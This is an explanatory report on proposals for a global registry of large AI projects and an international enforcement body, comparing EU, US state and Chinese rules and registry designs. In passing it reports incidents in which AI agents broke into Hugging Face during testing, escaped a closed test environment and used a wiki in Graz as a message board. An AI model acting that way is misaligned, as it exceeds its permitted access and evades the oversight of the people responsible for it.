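# A Global Registry of AI Development and an International Body Able to Penalise Reckless AI Projects

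## What are a global AI registry and an AI enforcement body?

A global AI registry is a proposed official list of large artificial intelligence projects in every country. Anyone running such a project would have to register it and state who is building what, where, and on which machines. An AI enforcement body is a proposed institution that could order a project to stop if its developers break agreed safety rules, or penalise the companies and states behind it. At the end of 2026, neither exists at world level, though some national and regional laws serve part of the same purpose.

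Proposals often treat the two ideas separately. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. It lists a "registry of crucial AI systems" as one task of a Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others proposed in 2023, and it groups that observatory with scientific panels like those that report on climate change. It places bodies that enforce standards or restrictions in a different model. The argument for combining a registry with an enforcement body is that the body could use the registry to find projects to examine, and developers would have a reason to register honestly if the body could penalise them.

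### Frontier AI, compute and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out. Compute is the amount of calculation a project uses, and engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The most important stage for this report is the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading runs last more than 100 days, which gives a regulator time to notice a run and stop it.

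A threshold is the level of compute, capability or spending above which a duty applies. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to identify models that pose "systemic risks". An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach the EU threshold in about 29 days.

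Regulators favor compute thresholds because compute tracks capability fairly well and developers can estimate it before a model exists. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. A rule that covers only the current "top five" keeps the number small, but a developer cannot be sure in advance whether the rule will apply to it.

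### Register, licence, verification, enforcement

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, plans to run 50,000 of those chips for 100 days. The run would use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seventeen times the European threshold.

A registry only requires Larkfield to disclose its plans. Before the training run, the company files a declaration that lists its owners, the data centre, the number of chips, the expected compute and the start date. The declaration might also include its safety framework, meaning its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Larkfield can then start without anyone's approval, and an official who thinks the project is reckless has no power under the registry to stop it.

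Under a licence, Larkfield needs official approval before it can use the chips or release the finished model. The burden of proof also moves to Larkfield, which has to justify going ahead, whereas under a register the authority would have to justify an objection.

Verification means checking Larkfield's declaration. Inspectors might visit the site, go through chip purchase records or read the power meter. They need to establish that the declaration is correct, for example that Larkfield really used 50,000 chips and not 80,000. They also need to establish completeness, meaning that Larkfield has no undeclared second data centre and that no other company has failed to declare. Even a perfect audit of the declared site can't establish completeness.

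Enforcement starts after someone breaks a rule. The body can order Larkfield to halt, fine it or cut off its supply of chips. If Larkfield's government protects it, the body can trigger sanctions against that government.

Real proposals mix these in different ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two of them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework with an evaluator who cannot block a model's release, so Larkfield could fail the test and release its model anyway. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator, in which the government can block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

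A scheme's name can also be misleading. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 commentary, describes a US testing programme that was voluntary on paper. It argues that the programme worked as a licence in practice, because the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and OpenAI limited its GPT 5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. It also says nobody knew what a developer had to do to qualify. This is one critic's reading, but it shows how a voluntary scheme can become a licence without any change to its written rules.

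### The problem the idea answers

Larkfield's investors collect most of the gain if its model works, but people in countries with no say over Larkfield share the loss if it fails badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm's systems during a test. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

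One country's law is not enough, because projects can move abroad. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, cite a 2013 proposal for a treaty to stop dangerous projects from moving to unregulated countries. They thought a project would need only talented researchers and "modest computing resources". But the largest training runs now need tens of thousands of chips, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all the leading ones, which makes a registry more practical.

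No outsider has a full list of AI developers and the systems they are building. The main public dataset of notable models is hand-picked, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a complete count. Developers are also disclosing less about the systems that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts (a measure of a model's size), dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

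Competition also makes it hard for a developer to slow down alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A month later, Altman told staff that the company could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for others to coordinate, according to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article relaying American reporting. Economists call this a collective action problem. All developers would be safer if everyone took care, but each gains by taking a little less care than the rest. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study when this problem arises. A common rule helps only if each developer expects it to bind the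 others.

All of this assumes that the danger is real. Fitzgerald and colleagues cited researchers who dismissed it because they thought AI that outsmarts people was impossible or too distant to merit attention. The claim that it is too distant is now harder to defend. Stanciuc reported that Altman, speaking at the Security Council, pointed to OpenAI's announcement earlier that month that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

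### The unofficial registers of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first attempt at something like a worldwide list. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), the institute's director, Seth Baum, searched for every active project aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. He found 45, almost all in the United States or countries allied with it.

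Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey with a broader search. They read earlier surveys, the field's journal and its conference proceedings, ran keyword searches on Google, LinkedIn, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up tips from readers of the first edition. No project declared itself to them. They counted a project as active if it had shown any visible update in the past three years, even if it had since disbanded. They classified each project by type of institution, country, size, military connections, stated goals, engagement with safety, and whether it published its code.

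They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. About half were in private companies, five were based in China, nine had identifiable military connections, and most were doing nothing about safety.

The revised 2017 count is the more useful result for anyone designing a registry. Of the 72 projects, 39 were new to the list, and 24 of those had already been active in 2017. The researchers raised the 2017 count from 45 to 70, so the first search had missed more than a third of what a better search later found. Some of the missed projects had no public presence in 2017, but many were found just by checking more sources. Fitzgerald and colleagues call 72 a lower bound because they used only public information and searched mainly in English. They also guarded against overcounting by separately listing the many projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

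A second weakness was the survey's definition of an AGI project. It left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. This was a sensible choice, since there were too many for three researchers to check one by one, but it meant that the list could include a hobbyist's GitHub page and omit a deep-learning laboratory that had not said it was trying to build AGI, however many chips it ran. The survey measured size mainly by staff. Roughly 50 full-time people made a project "large", and two of the four largest were brain-research projects in Lausanne. The researchers knew that the capacity to build AGI mattered more than headcount, but they used headcount because projects often did not publish their funding or computing power.

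The surveys stayed unofficial, and the main counts since then are based on compute rather than declared aims. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that probably used less but that it could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can make a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP appear to have used 1.3 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

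Lists of this kind also depend mostly on published models. Larkfield's run would usually stay invisible until Larkfield announced it.

### OpenAI's 2023 proposal

On 22 May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They wrote that the world would probably need an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a model, and set how securely the developer had to keep it. They thought tracking compute and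 energy use would make this workable. Companies would begin voluntarily, individual countries would follow, and the agency would come last.

Larkfield would have faced a great deal of verification under this plan, and some enforcement. It would apparently have needed a licence too, because the three founders listed licences and audits among the burdens that projects below the threshold should be spared. They named no penalty for a company or state that refused to cooperate. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime". That objection applies to some extent to their own plan, because an authority would need some surveillance to be sure that no project above the threshold had gone undeclared. A high threshold and the size of the data centres would limit how much it had to watch.

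No such agency exists. OpenAI's public position has since moved in two directions, and in the US it now favours stricter regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that in September 2026 the company asked for binding US rules, including the second step of the 2023 sequence, alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment.

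OpenAI's position on international regulation has softened. Quartz reported in 2023 that Altman wanted an agency to license the development of large models. The global standards that OpenAI proposed on 21 September 2026 "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

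In private, Altman seems to have kept the older idea. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October he described to staff three ways to develop AI safely. According to Huxiu, these were an IAEA-like regulator, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He leaned towards the regulator and rejected the single dominant company.

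OpenAI most recently proposed, on 30 November 2026, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey, or what would happen to a laboratory that disobeyed.

### Accuracy, penalties and consent

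A registry with penalties would have to fill those gaps. Above all, it would have to be accurate, because punishing a developer fairly requires a reliable account of what the developer did. Baum's first search missed more than a third of the projects, even though few of them had an obvious reason to hide. An authority with legal powers could demand answers that Baum could not, but the threat of penalties would also give reckless developers a reason to lie.

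Penalties are also hard to set. A fine that would ruin Larkfield might barely affect a company with a far richer backer, and it matters little to a government that runs the project itself.

A global AI registry and an enforcement body both depend on the consent of governments, because an international body can seldom inspect a data centre in a country that has not agreed to let it in. Since September 2026, more than twenty national leaders have called for international oversight of the largest AI projects, but the governments that host those projects may not accept inspections or penalties.

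## What do today's laws already register and punish?

The European Union, China and California already require AI developers to report to an authority, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. The EU lists models, China lists services, and New York will list companies. Most of these laws carry penalties.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies often build into their products. The rules apply to a developer, wherever it is based, once it places such a model on the EU market, according to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers have to do only the last two, unless their model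 poses a systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue in the notification that its model shouldn't be classified as a systemic risk. Larkfield, the hypothetical company planning a run seventeen times the threshold, would know from its plans that it was going to cross it, so on a plain reading its two weeks would start before training did.

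The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, though the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* makes this subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

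*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers. The Office can first demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists issues an alert, it can test the model and demand access to it, including to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before giving an order, it can open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

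Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

The Commission can fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access, as well as for breaking the safety rules. A registry needs this kind of rule, because it makes lying punishable even when the model has harmed nobody. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer that never notifies it. The Act allows fines for infringing its "relevant provisions", and the Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible, but not certain, that these include the duty to notify.

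The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

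The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's responsibilities without delaying enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office now also covers AI products that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

### Europe's first four months of enforcement

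The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already talking to them closely. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

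The incident reports have been harder to judge from outside. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that on 7 September the Commission confirmed it had a report from OpenAI about AI agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Four days later, Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

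Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed since. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use the Commission's other powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. None of the reports up to then mentions a fine or a withdrawn model.

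Understaffing is one likely reason for the slow start. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. Two months later, the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

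The Act also has a gap, because it generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The best-known incident happened during such testing, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to the *New York Times*, the exemption made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case.

### The American reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

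The United States briefly had something closer to a registry of projects. President Joe Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report any model they were training, or intended to train, using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

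The company had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of its safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. That speed is very roughly the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100 chips.

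This order's terms covered the plans, the machines and the owners before a model existed, which no law now in force does in full. The order itself set no fines, and it had little time to work. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

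Since then, federal officials have had no equivalent legal duty to rely on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, says outside evaluators see frontier models only at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. The government still has other leverage, as the revocation of public access to Anthropic's Fable model suggested, but no statute specifies what a developer must declare.

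### California, New York and Illinois

States have passed laws to fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's principle as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

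California law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that summarises their risk assessments. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to the large developers, and the state's attorney general must seek them in court.

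SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries cover unreleased models, where the EU's law is weakest, but they are self-reported and don't show when a training run starts or how many chips it uses.

The revenue test creates another gap. If Larkfield had billions from investors but only $200 million in sales, it could train a model far above the compute threshold and owe California no safety framework. Young companies that spend heavily before they sell anything may be the most important kind to register.

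It is too early to say how well SB 53 works. Ziosi's November 2026 report treats basic matters as choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. California sued OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face attack, but the case is about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, not about a missing declaration.

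New York's RAISE Act adds a register of large frontier developers. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026, in *New York RAISE Act*, that the state had opened registration ahead of 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The revenue threshold is again $500 million. Developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers, runs the scheme. The register will be short, because few companies train models this large and earn this much.

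Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which California's scheme lacks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

### The White House accord

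The federal government has meanwhile relied on companies' promises instead of imposing legal duties. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord is not only about future systems.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If the companies comply, their auditors will be in place a year before the first audits that Illinois requires. But the companies' commitments to the president are voluntary, so missing the deadline would not break any law.

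In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes a similar White House document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a path towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### China's filing systems

China has registered AI products for longer than any of these governments. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Each company describes the service, the type of algorithm and its purpose, and attaches a security self-assessment. In 2023 the government extended the duty to software that generates images, voices or text. The regulator publishes the filings in batches, and its lists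 now contain thousands of algorithms.

A second system covers generative AI services such as chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment as well as a filing. The regulator counted 302 completed filings at the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year. By then, another 105 applications that run on someone else's filed model had been registered through a simpler local procedure. The list of completed filings has grown since.

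Although this second system is called "filing", it works much like a licence, because companies generally wait for the regulator's approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The tests deal mainly with what the chatbot says. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and political content comes first on the standard's list of risks. The regulator therefore learns a good deal about censorship but little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operators' control.

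Fines under China's algorithm rules are small by European standards, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). A company that files false information also loses its filing. The threat of suspension matters more to a business than the fines. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website and suspended its text generator for 15 days.

China's generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model there for its own use without filing anything under these rules.

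### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What triggers the duty | What the developer reports, and to whom | Strongest penalty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market; heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification within two weeks, risk documents and incidents, to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall |
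| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Plans, security, test results and cluster location, to the federal government | No fine in the order itself |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
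| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Registration and incidents to the state; framework to the public | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Duties similar to California's | Compulsory annual audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Promise of a safety team and an outside auditor | None; voluntary |
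| China, algorithm filing | A public service that could influence opinion | Algorithm type, purpose and self-assessment, to the internet regulator | 100,000 yuan; suspension |
| China, generative AI filing | A public generative service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, to the internet regulator | Suspension of the service |

### What no current scheme records

These lists could not simply be merged into a world registry, because they record different things. An entry in New York's list is a company, an entry in the EU's is a model, and an entry in China's may be a chatbot that shares its model with dozens of others. Since Executive Order 14110 ended, none of these schemes has listed training runs or the chips used for them.

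Most of the schemes also record projects late. China's register lists a service around the time of its launch, and California's model reports appear on release. The EU's two-week rule can apply before training begins, but the Act covers developers who put their models on the European market. If Larkfield kept its model for its own researchers, or sold it only outside the EU, it could probably avoid notifying the Commission. The Hugging Face attack came from models that were still being tested, so a register that starts at release would have missed the dangerous stage.

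The authorities also cannot easily tell whether the entries are true. The open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and it calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including the compute figures. Developers themselves calculate the figure that determines whether a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can punish a false figure if it finds out, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best chance of learning of undeclared models.

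Military and secret work falls outside these laws. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public. The American state laws are aimed at commercial developers. A government that trained a frontier model in its own classified data centre would not have to register it under any of them.

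Each authority's power also stops at its own market or border. The Commission can order Larkfield to withdraw a model from Europe, but it can't stop Larkfield from training the next one in Texas. An American state could fine Larkfield, but it has no authority over a laboratory in Shenzhen that does no business in the state. None of these laws requires a government to show its register to another.

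Many other countries have less to share. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, which is simpler than registering the projects that cause them.

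## What should a registry record, and above what size of project?

Current laws list companies, models or services. A global registry could also list chips, data centres or training runs. This choice matters because it determines what officials learn, how early they learn it, and how easily a developer can stay off the list.

| Unit | What an entry reveals | When | How a developer could split or hide it |
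|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Who owns or rents the hardware, but not what it computes | From the factory onwards | Resell or smuggle chips, or forge their serial numbers |
| Data centre | Location and computing power, which limit what anyone can train there | During construction | Spread one run over several sites; a large site is hard to conceal |
| Training run | Who is building what, on which machines, with how much compute | Before or during training | Stop and restart under another name |
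| Model | Size, test results and uses | Reliably only after training | Rename versions, or keep the model in-house |
| Developer | Who is responsible and how to reach them | As soon as the company exists | Set up subsidiaries or shell companies |

Hardware records are available early but show little about what the chips are for. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. These figures show the balance between countries but don't identify individual projects. Chips are also easy to move. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

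A training run is closer to what a regulator wants to know about, but a developer can split it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, needs 1.7 × 10²⁶. It could train its model to 9 × 10²⁵, save it, and resume a month later as a "new" project that uses the remaining 8 × 10²⁵. Neither part reaches the threshold. To prevent this, the registry would have to count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer built on.

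A registry would work best if each training run's entry named the developer, the sites, the chips and the resulting models. An official could then notice a data centre with 50,000 chips and no declared run.

### Two designs for registering models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that each country keep its own registry. Developers would confidentially describe the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their large models, but would not hand over the models or the data. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A developer that deceived the registry would at least lose its registration, and using an unregistered model would be illegal.

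The three expected most developers who complied to be harmless, and thought registration would help reveal the ones who merited scrutiny. But officials can't use a registry to scrutinise a developer that never registered. Customers could expose an unregistered developer that sells its model by asking for proof of registration, though this wouldn't expose a laboratory that keeps its model for its own use.

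Hadfield also co-wrote a much more detailed version, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), published by the research group Convergence Analysis. The report proposes national registries that hold mostly information developers already have. Developers would not have to get a licence or meet a safety standard.

| Field | What the developer would state | What the design omits or leaves optional |
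|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Owners, board and revenue |
| Version | Unique name, release date, whether it is still on the market | |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, data or code | |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and average active parameters | |
| Compute | FLOP for training, retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% | Compute spent running the model |
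| Training data | Amount, to within 5%, and types, such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, kinds of layer, major innovations | Anything that would let a rival copy the model |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters; own machines or a named cloud provider | Location; number and type of chips recommended less strongly |
| Security | How the developer protects weights, data and code | |
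| Tests | Methods and results of any tests it has run | Any compulsory test |
| Uses | Main purposes in plain language, and major alternative uses | |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response | Direct monitoring by government |

McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry does not record location, which is its most serious gap if it is to serve an enforcement body, because inspectors need an address. They left location out because it could help saboteurs and would make developers resist the whole scheme. They also saw no immediate use for it, which was reasonable for a registry meant only to inform governments.

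Another problem is that developers would register a model before its public release rather than before training. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm earlier, for example if testers lose control of it, and they think governments should eventually see into development. But they argue that early entries would be unreliable and that developers would waste effort on models they never release. The Hugging Face attack makes this compromise look worse than it did in 2024. A developer could instead file a provisional entry with its planned compute and correct it when the run ends.

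To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into families, since GPT-3 had at least fifty variants. A developer would submit a full entry only when a new version exceeded the family's most capable model by about 20% in size, compute or training data. For other versions, it would report only the name. Read literally, this rule lets a developer double its compute in four releases, each 19% bigger than the last, without a full entry. Measuring the 20% from the last full entry would close the loophole. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would create constant pressure for little extra information.

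### A register of chips and their owners

A different design would register AI chips. Manufacturers would report each new chip's identifier to an international non-profit organisation, which would keep the list. Serial numbers would be enough at first. Later chips could hold a secret cryptographic key in the silicon and use it to sign messages. This would let inspectors check remotely that a chip is genuine, and make copies much harder to pass off.

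The buyer and seller would both confirm each chip sale, perhaps within seven days. The buyer's confirmation matters most, because without it a seller could keep the chips and claim to have sold them. Each buyer would have to name the people who control it, so that a shell company could not hide the owner. Cloud companies would report rentals, because several leading AI laboratories train on machines they don't own. Owners would also report chips they destroyed or lost, and a large loss would lead to an investigation.

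The list needs a way to remove chips sold in small, low-risk sales, so that a gamer who buys one graphics card does not have to register it. Because someone could later collect thousands of these chips, the design makes a large buyer responsible for putting them back on the list. Manufacturers could also pay a refundable deposit of, say, 5% of each chip's price, which the organisation would return to the current owner over five years. On 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, the deposit would total $40 million, enough to make most owners keep their records up to date.

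Such a register would show officials who could train a frontier model but not who was training one, because the same chips can also run models or forecast the weather.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A developer can calculate its training compute in two ways. One uses the model and its data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a small piece of data, such as a word or part of one. Each token passes forward through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.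 Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. The formula should count only these, which is one reason to record their number.

The other calculation uses the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend some of the time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

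If the registry holds both sets of figures, an official can compare them. Larkfield's chips and dates imply 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on 29 trillion tokens. If Larkfield declared only 12 trillion tokens, more than half its compute would be unaccounted for. The official could then ask Larkfield about the gap, which might have a good explanation, such as failed experiments.

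### How many models would a threshold catch?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed two common thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. They projected that AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models as developers had from 2017 to 2023. As of April 2025, about 30 models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028.

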